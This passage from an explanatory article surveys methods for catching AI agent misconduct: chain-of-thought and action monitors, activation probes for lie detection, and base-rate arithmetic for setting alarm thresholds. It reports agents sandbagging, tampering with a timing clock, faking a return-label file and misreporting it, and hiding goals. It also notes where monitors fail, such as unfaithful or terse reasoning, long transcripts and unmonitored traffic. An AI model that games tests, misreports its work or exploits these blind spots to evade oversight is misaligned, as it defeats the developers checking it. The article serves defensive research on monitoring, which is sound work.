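| Best recall at a 5% false positive rate | 87% | 78% |
| Effect of hiding the chain of thought | Little difference | Clearly worse |

METR chose 5% because its researchers could handle roughly that rate of false alarms during an evaluation. The results are for monitors available in 2025.

An agent that cheats on a coding task usually leaves the cheat in its code, where a monitor can find it without reading the reasoning. If an agent fails on purpose, though, its wrong answer looks like any other unless the reasoning reveals that it knew the right one. This is consistent with the last row, but few of the reward-hacking transcripts had a visible chain of thought, so the evidence for "little difference" is weak.

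The sandbagging figures are probably too optimistic, because an agent that writes "I want to sabotage this task" is much easier to catch than one that doesn't state its intent. The monitors did about as well when METR made the reasoning shorter or vaguer, mixed languages in it, or filled it with irrelevant chatter, but these edits still left traces of the original reasoning. METR warns against relying on transcript monitoring to catch real sandbagging, which might show up only when researchers compare an agent's results across many tasks.

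Monitors also missed some obvious cases. In one, an agent that had to make code run faster tampered with the clock that timed it. The monitor, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the transcript a score of 0, with a false explanation that the agent had not interfered with any timers, which would have misled a reviewer who read only the explanation.

Most monitors almost always scored either 0 or 10, so moving the threshold from 4 to 7 would change very little. A developer who wanted to halve the number of flags might have no good way to choose which ones to keep. GPT-5, the best monitor in the test, used more of the scale.

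### How much the monitor should read

In early 2026 another group of researchers found that monitors often do no better when they read more of the transcript. They gave some agents an ordinary task along with a harmful side task, and compared them with agents that had only the ordinary task. The tasks involved personal assistance, machine-learning engineering and short programming problems.

The researchers then compared four kinds of monitor. One read only the agent's actions, one read only its chain of thought, and one read both. In the fourth, one model read everything and picked out the most suspicious passages, and a second model, which saw only those passages and a description of the agent's main task, scored them.

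The two-step method did best in seven of the eight combinations of monitor model and setting. Reading only the actions did worst in five of the eight and best in none. So the chain of thought contains useful evidence, but a monitor that reads all of it may misjudge that evidence.

The researchers think this happened because agents often wrote openly about the side task. That made it look as though the user had asked for it, even though the monitor also had the user's instructions, which included no such request. In the log example, the agent's calm explanation that clearing production would also free up space might similarly make the deletion seem like part of the job. A second model that received only the request and the deletion command would be more likely to notice that they don't match.

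The two-step method caught 16.8 percentage points more sabotage on the programming problems than the next best method, with the small model GPT-4.1-mini as monitor and a false positive rate of 1%. Using the larger GPT-4.1 for the second step raised the advantage to 31.5 points and added little to the cost, because the second model reads only a few passages. On the personal-assistance tasks, however, the first model often classified the side task as legitimate and failed to pass on the worst passages. The researchers don't yet recommend the method for practical use.

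A monitor that read only an agent's reasoning caught less sabotage when that reasoning was long. It caught 61.7% of subtle sabotage by Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning, but only 20.0% with extended reasoning on, when the transcripts were about ten times as long. With the best filtering, however, models that reasoned at length were easier to catch than those that didn't. Monitors that relied on reasoning also did much better when agents believed nobody would read it.

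These findings fit METR's. METR hid the entire chain of thought and lost evidence of sandbagging, while the two-step method removes most of the text but is meant to keep the incriminating parts.

### Measuring monitorability

Developers also need to know whether a new model is harder to monitor than the last one. Guan and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to measure this. They define monitorability as how accurately a monitor can predict a chosen fact about what an agent did, such as whether the agent cheated or whether a hint affected its answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definition.

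The score, called g-mean², multiplies two rates. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), which also uses it as its main measure, gives the formula:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is recall, and the true negative rate is the share of innocent cases that the monitor doesn't flag. In the earlier batch of 10,000 coding sessions, recall was 80% and the false positive rate was 2%, so the score is 0.80 × 0.98 = 0.78. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0. Flagging by coin toss scores 0.25. The formula doesn't include the base rate, so a good score doesn't guarantee good precision. In this batch, 71% of the flags were wrong.

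Guan and colleagues' suite has three kinds of test. In an intervention test, researchers change the agent's task, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to detect whether the change affected the answer. In a process test, the monitor has to work out which steps the agent took, such as which theorem it used to solve a problem. In an outcome test, the monitor has to predict a property of the result, such as whether the agent's code cheats.

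Their main findings were that monitorability generally improves as models reason longer, and that monitors do much better with the chain of thought than with actions alone. OpenAI found the same patterns when it ran the suite on GPT-6 Astra. But at most lengths, Astra's chains of thought were less monitorable than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's were also much shorter at the same reasoning setting, and more often empty or nearly empty. Most of the gap in monitorability closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of equal length.

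In one test, a patient's stated opinion changed Astra's answers to health questions. Astra's reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification, so a monitor had little chance of detecting the patient's influence.

A g-mean² score depends on the agent, the monitor and the test, so small differences are hard to interpret. Astra scored higher than its predecessor when monitors read only its actions, partly because it hid confidential figures more clumsily. In another test, most of the apparent misses were disagreements between the monitor and the grader whose answers were treated as correct. Some arose because the user had approved the action in a later message that the monitor couldn't see.

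Lower monitorability also makes it harder to tell whether a model behaves better. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI presents this as evidence of better alignment, and its other tests support that view. But the number of correct flags also depends on recall, the share of misconduct that the monitor catches. If recall had fallen from 80% to 60%, half as many correct flags would mean that misconduct had fallen by only a third.

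### Reasoning that leaves out what mattered

A chain of thought can be long and readable and still leave out the real reason for an answer. One explanation is that the model already knew its answer and wrote the reasoning afterwards to justify it. Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that, if so, monitors should be reliable on harder tasks, where the model can't reach the answer without reasoning.

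Bürger and colleagues used a difficult medical-diagnosis task to test whether a model's reasoning mentions the facts that influence its answers. They compared how often the model gave the correct diagnosis with and without a particular fact in the case notes, such as the patient's sex. If the model is right 50% of the time with the fact and 40% without it, then at least (50 − 40) / 50 = 20% of its correct answers with the fact depended on it. Its reasoning should mention the fact as an influence in at least 20% of those answers.

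The researchers counted only cases where the model got the answer less than 1% of the time without reasoning. Even then, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and another clinical fact influenced at least 24%. The model almost never mentioned either influence in its reasoning. All four models they tested, from the Qwen 3 and Gemma 4 families, showed failures of this kind.

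The researchers think this happens because a model may need written reasoning for one part of a task but not another. It might have to convert laboratory values step by step, then take the patient's sex into account without mentioning it. They expect monitoring to work better when the misconduct itself needs many consecutive steps of reasoning. OpenAI's tests support this. Astra could sometimes evade monitors when told to, but a monitor that read everything always caught side tasks that required long reasoning.

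This would make an elaborate plan easier to catch than a small bias or a quick decision to get a question wrong. But the diagnosis task is harmless, and nobody yet knows how many kinds of real misconduct need long reasoning.

How much a monitor can learn from a model's written reasoning will change as models improve. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, measured the difficulty of the mathematics problems Astra could solve without writing out its reasoning. Astra's "time horizon", a measure of problem difficulty in minutes, was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute cautioned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. Training can also make a model's written reasoning less informative.

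### Long transcripts and missing ones

Some transcripts are too long for a monitor to read well at once. METR splits them into chunks and repeats the first five messages at the start of each chunk, so that the monitor always has the task description. In the log example, this works if the employee mentions the production server at the beginning. But if the employee adds the rule in message 40 and the agent deletes the files in message 300, the monitor may see the deletion without seeing the rule and treat it as routine.

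Most of the evidence on accuracy comes from tasks shorter than those agents now do. The experiments on how much a monitor should read gave robust results only for tasks of 1,000 to 40,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). An agent that works for a day can produce far more text, so the figures may not hold for it.

Outside monitors may also not get the full chain of thought. The UK AI Security Institute had planned to use summaries of Astra's reasoning to monitor its cybersecurity tests. According to OpenAI, up to 80% of these summaries were missing in long simulated attacks. A monitor missing that many summaries has to rely mostly on the agent's actions, which were the weakest source of evidence in most of the earlier comparisons.

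Other transcripts never reach a monitor. In March 2026, OpenAI's internal system missed just under 0.1% of coding traffic, mostly from custom-built or local setups. Anthropic's published figures imply at least 50 million transcripts a week, and 0.1% of that would be at least 50,000. The missing transcripts also aren't a random sample, because an engineer who runs an agent through a home-made tool may well be trying something unusual. The rate of misconduct there could therefore differ from the rate in monitored traffic. Customers who use Chat Completions have a larger gap because they never get alerts from OpenAI's misalignment monitor.

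## Detectors that read a model's internal activations

A monitor relies on what an agent writes and does, so it is less reliable when the agent's written reasoning is missing or leaves out what mattered. A probe uses activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, which are there whether or not the model writes out any reasoning.

A language model passes each token of text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a new list of numbers based on that token and the text before it. Qwen3.5-397B, a large Chinese model, has 60 layers, and each list contains 4,096 numbers. Engineers don't choose what these numbers represent, but researchers have found that combinations of them often track properties of the text. They hope that one such property is whether the model believes what it is saying.

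Reading activations requires access to the model itself. A developer can probe its own models, and anyone can probe a model with downloadable weights, but a company that rents a closed model usually can't.

### The linear probe

The simplest probe uses logistic regression, like the classifier that scored the laptop payment, but with activations as its inputs:

s = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

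Here the *h*s are the activations at one layer for one token, the *w*s are the weights and *b* is a constant. Researchers run labelled transcripts through the model, without changing it, and record the activations. They then use software to find the weights that best separate lies from honest statements.

Suppose a model had only two activations per token, and training produced weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −1. If the activations at the end of a lie are 1.5 and 0.5, then s = 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which gives a score of 0.82. If the activations at the end of an honest statement are 0.5 and 1, then s = 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, and the score is 0.27.

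A fraud investigator can see that the change of continent raised the laptop's score, but a probe's inputs are activations, which a reviewer can't interpret in this way. A reviewer who receives a flag with a score of 0.82 still has to search the transcript to find what the agent did.

### Asking a follow-up question

A lie may be one sentence in a long reply, which makes it hard to know which token to read. Hollinsworth and colleagues address this by adding a question at the end, such as "Did you respond truthfully?", and writing the answer themselves. They run the probe once with "Yes." as the answer and once with "No." as the answer. After a lie, "Yes." is a second lie and "No." is a confession. After an honest reply, "Yes." is true and "No." is a lie.

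The contrast score is the first result minus the second. In the toy example, if the probe gives 0.82 after "Yes." and 0.30 after "No.", the contrast is 0.52. For an honest reply, the scores might be 0.27 and 0.75, a contrast of −0.48. If an alarming topic raised both scores by 0.1, the contrast would stay the same. The procedure resembles a polygraph test, except that the model doesn't choose its answer.

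Asking a suitable question can also help detect omissions. The agent that deleted production logs truthfully told its user that it had removed the old logs, so its message contained no falsehood to detect. But the answer "No" to the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" would be false.

The wording matters most for small models. In one set of tests, changing the question moved a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33 on a 2-billion-parameter model, but by no more than 0.06 on models of the same family with 9 billion or more parameters.

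### A dataset of knowing falsehoods

To train their probes, Hollinsworth and colleagues built FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), a set of 163,016 labelled transcripts. Exactly half contain a knowing falsehood, meaning that the model's last reply asserts something the model believes to be false. The researchers count a model as believing a statement if it meets any of three tests.

| Test of belief | What it requires | Example |
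|---|---|---|
| Contextual evidence | The transcript contains clear evidence for the statement | A tool reports that a customer's account is on hold, and the assistant says it is in good standing |
| Neutral elicitation | The model makes the statement when nothing pushes it to say otherwise | The model gives the same answer to a question ten times out of ten, then switches when it gets a misleading hint |
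| Belief instilled by training | The model could not have done well in training without learning the statement | Researchers train a model to pursue a hidden goal, and it denies having one |

A knowing falsehood can be true by accident, if the model is wrong about the facts. An honest mistake doesn't count.

The training labels rely on the first test and on well-known facts that any competent model should have learned. These labels can be reused across models because the assistant's claim about the account contradicts the tool's report whichever model reads the transcript. The other two tests depend on the particular model, so the researchers kept them for evaluation.

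About three-quarters of the transcripts come from existing datasets, to which the researchers added a follow-up question and an honest or dishonest answer. "Yes" is honest after a true reply and a lie after a false one, so a probe can't do well by learning that one answer always means lying. The researchers estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong, based on how often Claude Fable 5 disagreed with samples of them when it applied a written rubric.

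Most of the transcripts are artificial, and only 5.5% include any reasoning. Most of the lies also came from models other than the ones being probed, often in response to instructions that the researchers then removed from the transcript.

### Probes against text monitors

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained four types of probe on FIBS. The simplest averages linear probes from six layers, and the most complex is a small neural network that reads many tokens and all six layers together. They tested the probes in two environments, SHADE-Arena and BashArena, where some agents had secret instructions to carry out a harmful side task. An AI judge marked the step at which each of these agents began the side task, and every later step counted as misconduct.

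In SHADE-Arena, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 and the best text monitor had 0.977. In BashArena, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976. These gaps are small, but the detectors differed much more in recall, the share of misconduct steps that they flagged. The table compares recall in SHADE-Arena on three large agents for the best of the four probes and the best of the commercial models used as monitors (Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol).

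| Agent | Probe, 1% false positives | Commercial monitor, 1% | Probe, 5% | Commercial monitor, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 73.0% | 0% | 93.6% | 77.0% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 45.6% | 0% | 78.9% | 88.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 64.5% | 65.1% | 89.2% | 92.0% |

The zeros arose because so many innocent steps had the maximum suspicion score that no threshold could keep false positives down to 1%, not because the monitors flagged nothing as suspicious. The Claude models' safety filters blocked some requests, and the researchers counted each blocked step as maximally suspicious. GPT-6.1 Sol gave many innocent steps the maximum score of 100. METR's monitors had a similar problem, since most of them almost always gave scores of either 0 or 10.

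Monitors built on open-weight models gave usable scores at 1%, but the best probe beat them on all three agents. Qwen3.5-397B, for example, flagged 30.2% of the misconduct steps when it monitored its own transcripts. At 5%, however, a commercial monitor beat the best probe on two of the three agents. These probes would therefore help a developer that can review only a few flags more than one that can tolerate many false alarms.

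The comparison gave the probe two advantages over the text monitors. The text monitors had no access to the agents' reasoning, and in the earlier experiments monitors that read only actions tended to do worst. The text monitors also had no access to the secret instructions, which were in the agent's prompt and so could affect the activations that the probe read. The probe must have detected more than the instructions, because the innocent steps included steps the same agents took before starting the side task. But an agent that developed a harmful goal by itself would have no such instructions in its prompt.

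Probes are still attractive because they take far less compute to run than a second large model. They work well only on fairly capable agents, though. On the smallest Qwen model, the best probe flagged only 14% of misconduct steps at a 1% false positive rate. Hollinsworth and colleagues also found that performance was still improving when they ran out of training data, so a larger dataset might help.

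### The same denial from two models

Researchers trained a model to steer business customers who asked about graphics chips towards Bird Labs, a fictional cloud company, and to deny having this goal. A second model, with a different hidden goal, truthfully denied having the Bird Labs one. With the reasoning removed, the two denials looked alike, so no text monitor could tell them apart, but a probe separated the lying model from the honest one with an AUROC of 0.995.

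The Bird Labs model also behaved normally whenever its prompt described the customer as a free user, and it gave free users the same denial it gave business customers. At a threshold set for 2% false positives, the probe flagged only 2% of the denials to free users but 94% of those to business customers. The two prompts differed by one line. This is strong evidence that the probe responded to something besides the words of the denial.

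The probe did best on Bird Labs, one of eight models with hidden goals. Across all eight, its median AUROC was 0.91, and at a 2% false positive rate it caught a median of 40% of lies. The researchers also asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to the two possible answers. This method also had a median AUROC of 0.91, and it caught a median of 39% of lies at the same false positive rate.

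The two methods often caught different lies. For a model that secretly assumed its user was a woman, asking caught 74% of the lies and the probe 48%. For a model that gave flattering feedback to certain researchers, asking caught 7% and the probe 42%. Using both might catch more lies than either alone, but would probably also raise the false positive rate.

These figures may also be too high for the cases where developers most need a probe. The researchers kept only lies that a chain-of-thought monitor had flagged. This helped ensure that the labels were right, but it excluded lies whose reasoning didn't reveal the goal, which are the ones a text monitor would miss.

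### A high AUROC with low recall

Probes can also miss most lies despite a high AUROC. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave agents everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and music apps, then added a reason to misreport the result. In one task, agents had to forward a return label to the user's friend, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user this, while another wrote its own text file under the original filename, emailed it and reported that it had sent the printable label.

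An AI judge compared each agent's report with the record of the agent's actions. The researchers then trained a probe to detect reports that the judge had labelled false. On transcripts from Google's Gemini models, the probe's AUROC was 0.979. The test included 37 transcripts with false reports.

| False positive rate | False reports caught |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7 of 37 (18.9%) |
| 2% | 21 of 37 (56.8%) |
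| 5% | 37 of 37 (100%) |

AUROC equals one minus the average share of innocent cases that outscore a guilty one. According to the table, 7 false reports were outscored by less than 1% of innocent cases, another 14 by between 1% and 2%, and the last 16 by between 2% and 5%. Taking the middle of each range, the average is

(7 × 0.5% + 14 × 1.5% + 16 × 3.5%) / 37 = 2.2%

This gives an AUROC of 0.978, almost exactly the reported figure. A false report that scores just below the top 3% of innocent cases barely lowers the AUROC, but a detector set to a 1% or 2% false positive rate misses it.

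This calculation assumes that false positives and catches are counted in the same unit, but Zhang and colleagues counted false positives per turn and catches per transcript. Their agents' transcripts averaged 16 turns. If false alarms were independent, a 2% rate per turn would mean that 28% of honest 16-turn transcripts were flagged at least once (1 − 0.98¹⁶). False alarms probably cluster in certain transcripts, so the true share may be lower, but it could still be far above 2%. The 56.8% is also imprecise because it is based on only 37 false reports, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 41% to 71%.

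Because Google doesn't release Gemini's activations, Zhang and colleagues replayed the transcripts through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and used their probe on its activations instead. The probe can therefore detect a contradiction between the agent's report and its earlier actions, but not information that Gemini represented internally and didn't write down. In that respect, it is more like a text monitor that is cheap to run than like the Bird Labs probe.

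### Probes that fail in new settings

A probe that works on one kind of deception may fail on another, as Natarajan, Jain and colleagues found in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026). They trained probes by giving the model Gemma 2 9B the same simple factual statements under two instructions, one to pretend to be an honest person and the other to pretend to be a deceptive one. Because the words (for example, "The blue whale is the") were the same in both cases, the probe had to learn the effect of the instruction.

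The researchers repeated this with other pairs of instructions, including some about specific kinds of deception such as bluffing or concealment. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance, far more than the choice of layer or facts. They then tested the probes on ten datasets.

| Probe | Mean AUROC over ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Standard instructions | 0.689 |
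| Best single probe | 0.721 |
| Best specialised probe for each dataset, chosen afterwards | 0.797 |

The last figure is optimistic because the researchers used the test results to choose each probe, and a developer wouldn't know beforehand which kind of lie to expect. Still, some of the differences were large. On a dataset where the model was pressured to deny facts it knew, the standard probe's AUROC was 0.374, worse than guessing, while a probe trained on instructions about lying under pressure reached 0.697.

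When Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe on part of the dataset it would be tested on, its AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. So the activations nearly always differed between honest and deceptive replies, but the difference a probe learned in one setting often didn't carry over to another.

FIBS is more encouraging because its probes worked on sabotage, hidden goals and politically censored answers. These probes had far more training data, and most of the models were larger. Variety seems to have mattered less than quantity. With 15,000 or more training transcripts, drawing them from more of the 28 sources changed the AUROC by at most 0.015. But that experiment used only SHADE-Arena, so variety may still matter for other kinds of lie.

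A threshold that works on one test can also fail on another. In the test with misleading hints, Hollinsworth and colleagues used thresholds that gave 5% false positives on FIBS. On seven of the nine models, their most complex probe flagged 0% to 7% of honest answers. On the other two, which use the fewest parameters to process each token, the two more complex probes flagged 20% to 97%.

A probe can rank almost everything backwards. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) rewarded a model for telling an ally a secret number (0 or 1) and telling a rival the other number.

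| Who asks | Secret | Rewarded answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher trains a probe to read the secret, using only conversations with allies. The secret and the rewarded answer are always the same in those conversations, so the labels can't determine which of the two the probe learns. If it learns the rewarded answer, it will be wrong about every secret when a rival asks.

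A probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds scored 1.000 on the same activations. A researcher who saw only the first result might conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth, when the truth was still easy to read from its activations.

The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from including rivals. And because the prompt stated the secret, the probe may have read a stored copy of the prompt rather than the model's belief. The reversal also didn't occur in two models that gave rivals the same answer whatever the secret was. The ally-only method reached AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969 on those models.

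A developer can't safely build a lie detector from honest conversations alone. FIBS avoids this mistake by pairing honest and dishonest answers, but that requires examples of lying that researchers can label with confidence.

### Are the labels right?

Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that such examples are scarce. They focus mainly on strategic deception, in which a model says something to produce a particular belief in someone else. Many apparent examples have simpler explanations.

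Researchers can train a model to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice. The model may have learned only a reflex to the name, as an opossum plays dead when threatened, without trying to make Alice believe anything. A detector that catches this reflex might not catch a planned lie.

Another is role-play. One prompt in MASK, a widely used honesty test, gives the model the role of a Secret Service agent guarding a secure facility and a reason to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the president a false assurance, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as if writing a story. When the researchers asked Gemini who would write prompts like those in MASK, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

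A prompt may also change what the model believes. Smith and his co-workers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to persuade Gemini otherwise. If the prompt changed Gemini's belief, "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake.

FIBS answers the first objection by targeting knowing falsehoods, whatever the motive. Its probes can therefore catch a planned lie if it includes a falsehood, but a flag doesn't show whether the lie was planned. The probes aren't designed to detect misleading statements that are literally true, though they could catch a false statement given in answer to a follow-up question.

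Under the FIBS rubric for checking labels, playing a role never makes a false assertion truthful. This rule makes the labels consistent, but the dataset includes 8,000 transcripts based on MASK and thousands more from games in which players have to lie, so a probe trained on it may partly learn to recognise a model playing a liar. The sabotage tests don't rule this out, because those agents were following instructions too.

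The contextual test of belief is the most convincing answer to the third objection. If a tool has just reported that an account is on hold, the assistant almost certainly has reason to believe it. The neutral test is weaker because it assumes that a belief stays the same under pressure, which Smith and colleagues question. They also warn that training a model on a belief doesn't guarantee that the model will hold it.

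One of the eight hidden-goal models illustrates this last problem. Researchers had trained it to answer maths questions wrongly in English but correctly in Spanish, and to deny doing so. The probe caught only 5% of its denials at a 2% false positive rate, with an AUROC of 0.63. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not have believed it had this goal when asked about it without prior context. When they put one of its deliberately wrong answers earlier in the conversation, the AUROC rose to 0.93.

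The example may have reminded the model of its goal, after which the probe worked as intended. But the example also added evidence of the goal to the transcript, which made the denial more like the contextual falsehoods in the training data. Without an independent way to establish what the model believed, it is hard to tell whether the probe originally failed or the labels were wrong.

Smith and colleagues suggest that agents may provide better examples of lying than chatbots, because an agent's actions can contradict its words. If an agent searches for a file, finds it, edits it and then says that no such file exists, its actions are good evidence that it knew otherwise. Researchers would still have to rule out that the agent was confused or had lost part of the conversation before calling the statement a lie.

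## Setting the threshold when misconduct is rare

The better monitors and probes catch most misconduct when their thresholds are set to flag 1% or 5% of innocent cases. Those thresholds may be impractical when misconduct is rare. If one case in 10,000 involves misconduct, flagging 1% of innocent cases produces about a hundred false alarms for every real case.

### From error rates to precision

If 100 out of a million agent runs involve misconduct, a monitor with 90% recall flags 90 of them. With a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 runs without misconduct. Only 90 of its 10,089 flags are correct, so its precision is 0.9%, and a reviewer has to read about 112 flags to find one real case.

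The general formula follows from the same steps. Let *b* be the base rate, *r* the recall and *q* the false positive rate. The share of all runs that are guilty and flagged is *br*, and the share that are innocent and flagged is (1 − *b*)*q*. Precision is the first divided by the sum of the two:

precision = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*q*)

| False positive rate | True flags | False flags | Precision |
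|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

Better recall would hardly improve precision. At a false positive rate of 1%, a monitor that caught all 100 cases would still have a precision of 1.0%.

It is sometimes easier to work with odds:

odds that a flag is correct = *b* / (1 − *b*) × *r* / *q*

If 1 run in 10,000 involves misconduct, the odds of misconduct in a given run are 1 to 9,999. A flag from a monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate multiplies those odds by 90, to about 1 to 111. For half of all flags to be right, a flag would have to multiply the odds by 9,999, which at 90% recall requires a false positive rate of about 0.009%. As a rule of thumb, most flags will be wrong unless the false positive rate is lower than the base rate.

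Anthropic's monitors flag only one to two transcripts per thousand, far below 1%. But if misconduct were as rare as in this example, at most 5% to 10% of those flags could be correct, even if the monitors caught every case.

The last row of the table describes a much better monitor than the second row. A developer can't turn the second monitor into the last one by raising its threshold, because that would lower recall along with the false positive rate.

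It is also hard to prove that a monitor has a false positive rate of 0.01%. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) describes the usual method of setting the threshold at the score that 5% of innocent runs exceed. A few hundred innocent runs are enough to set that threshold reasonably well, but they are too few for a 0.01% threshold, which only one innocent run in 10,000 should exceed.

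METR's MALT dataset has 1,014 transcripts that people have confirmed as harmless. If a monitor flagged none of them, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as 0.3% (at 95% confidence), or 3,000 false flags per million harmless runs. To show that the rate is below 0.01%, a developer would need about 30,000 harmless runs without a single false flag, and someone would have to verify that those runs were harmless. METR concludes that its monitors can be useful to people who have time to review some false positives, but need a lot of improvement for uses where only a very small number is acceptable.

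### Spies and intruders

Government employers faced the same problem of detecting rare misconduct long before AI agents existed. To screen staff at its laboratories for spies, the US Department of Energy used the polygraph, which records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) illustrates the problem with an imaginary workforce of 10,000 that includes 10 spies.

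| Threshold | Spies who fail the test | Loyal employees who fail | Share of failures who are spies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 8 of 10 | 1,598 of 9,990 | 0.5% |
| Strict | 2 of 10 | 39 of 9,990 | 4.9% |

The false positive rates in the two rows are 16% and 0.4%. The council assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, which is the same measure as AUROC. A single test with that AUROC would produce both rows if its scores followed bell curves, so moving the threshold only reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. The strict test classifies more than 99.5% of people correctly, but a test that everybody passed would classify 99.9% correctly.

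The council thought 0.90 was more than a polygraph could achieve in screening. The council estimated accuracy from 57 studies of specific incidents, mostly mock crimes, and expected them to overstate how well the test works in the field. Screening questions also have to be vague. For example, an employee may be asked whether they have ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person. Some employees won't know whether a truthful answer is yes or no.

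The base rate is another reason screening is harder than investigating an incident. Suppose a document has gone missing and only ten people had access to it, so each has a 10% chance of being the culprit before the test. Someone who failed the same test at the sensitive threshold would then have a 36% chance of being the culprit, compared with 0.5% when the whole workforce is screened. AI developers can expect a similar difference. A monitor might be quite useful for searching the twenty transcripts of agents that had access to a deleted database, even if it is nearly useless for searching all of last week's transcripts.

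The council concluded that the test wasn't accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on when screening staff. If an agency used it anyway, a failed test should only start a detailed investigation, not decide anyone's career. The council thought polygraphs might still deter spies or prompt confessions, because those effects depend on whether employees believe in the test. But managers who trusted it too much might relax other precautions, even though 8 of the 10 spies would have passed under the strict threshold.

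Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) presents a similar calculation for software that detects break-ins to computer networks. A small network with a couple of dozen users might produce a million log records a day. If there are two intrusions a day and each affects ten records, the base rate is 20 in a million, or 0.002%.

| False positive rate | Recall | Precision |
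|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 100% | 67% |
| 0.001% | 70% | 58% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 2% |

These figures are also correct, except that Axelsson rounds the first one down to 66%. If each alarm covers a group of ten records, the false positive rate of 0.1% produces 100 false alarms a day, and the rate of 0.001% produces one.

One false alarm a day takes little time to check, but Axelsson worried that a security officer who found half the alarms to be false might start ignoring all of them. In 2000 there were no experiments on this in computer security, so Axelsson relied on research about people who run power stations, paper mills and large ships. It suggested that most operators would have lost faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false.

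That may be too pessimistic for people whose whole job is to check alerts. Banks still employ fraud investigators, although even with the best classifier in the earlier comparison, 62 of every 100 flagged cards would have been genuine. The security officer in Axelsson's example probably had other duties, as would an engineer who receives alerts about an AI agent while working on something else.

### Adding a second check

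Checking flags a second time can raise precision without a near-perfect monitor. Suppose the monitor with the 1% false positive rate passes its 10,089 flags to a second check that keeps 90% of the true ones. Precision then depends on how many false flags the second check lets through.

| Second check | True flags left | False flags left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
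| Passes 1% of false flags | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Passes 20% of false flags | 81 | 2,000 | 4% |

If the two checks make unrelated mistakes, each multiplies the odds by 90, so together they multiply them by 8,100. Adding the second check makes an ordinary monitor nearly as precise as one with a false positive rate of 0.01%, but lowers recall from 90% to 81%. Because the second check reads only about one run in a hundred, it can cost about a hundred times as much per run as the first before the total cost doubles.

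The last row shows what happens when the checks share errors. If a manager had phoned to approve deleting the production logs, two monitors reading the same transcript would probably both flag the agent wrongly, however capable the second one was. A check that looked up the company's approvals would be much less likely to repeat the mistake. Using a different source of information is therefore likely to help more than adding another model that reads the same transcript.

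A developer can easily miss this problem by testing the checks separately. A second check might flag only 1% of randomly chosen innocent runs but 20% of the innocent runs that the first check wrongly flagged, because those runs look the most like misconduct. The 20% rate is the one that matters, and the developer can measure it only by running the second check on the first one's false flags.

When doctors screen for a rare disease, they give many people an imperfect test and then give those who test positive a more accurate one, which is often more expensive or invasive. The National Research Council found that no such follow-up test existed for the polygraph. There were good theoretical reasons to think that combining the polygraph with other methods would help, but the council found no serious research on such combinations.

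### What a miss costs

The right threshold also depends on how much harm a false alarm does compared with a miss, which this arithmetic doesn't measure. A precision of 1% would be far too low for blocking card payments but very good for finding bombs in luggage, because missing a bomb does far more harm than searching a harmless bag.

Let *p* be the probability that a particular run involves misconduct, C_FP the cost of flagging an innocent run and C_FN the cost of missing a guilty one. If the system flags the run, the expected cost of error is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. If it doesn't, the expected cost is *p* × C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

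*p* × C_FN > (1 − *p*) × C_FP

and rearranging gives the rule:

flag when *p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Suppose a false flag wastes €50 of a reviewer's time. The threshold then falls quickly as misses become more expensive.

| Cost of a miss | Flag when the probability of misconduct exceeds |
|---|---|
| €50 | 50% |
| €5,000 | 1% |
| €500,000 | 0.01% |
| €50 million | 0.0001% |

In the example of a million runs, the base rate is 0.01%. If a miss costs more than about €500,000, then under the rule the developer should review even a run for which the monitor provides no evidence either way. Reviewing all million runs would cost about €50 million, the same as missing 100 cases at €500,000 each. For catastrophic misconduct, then, the developer should review every run, and one who can't afford that might do better to prevent the agent from taking the dangerous action at all.

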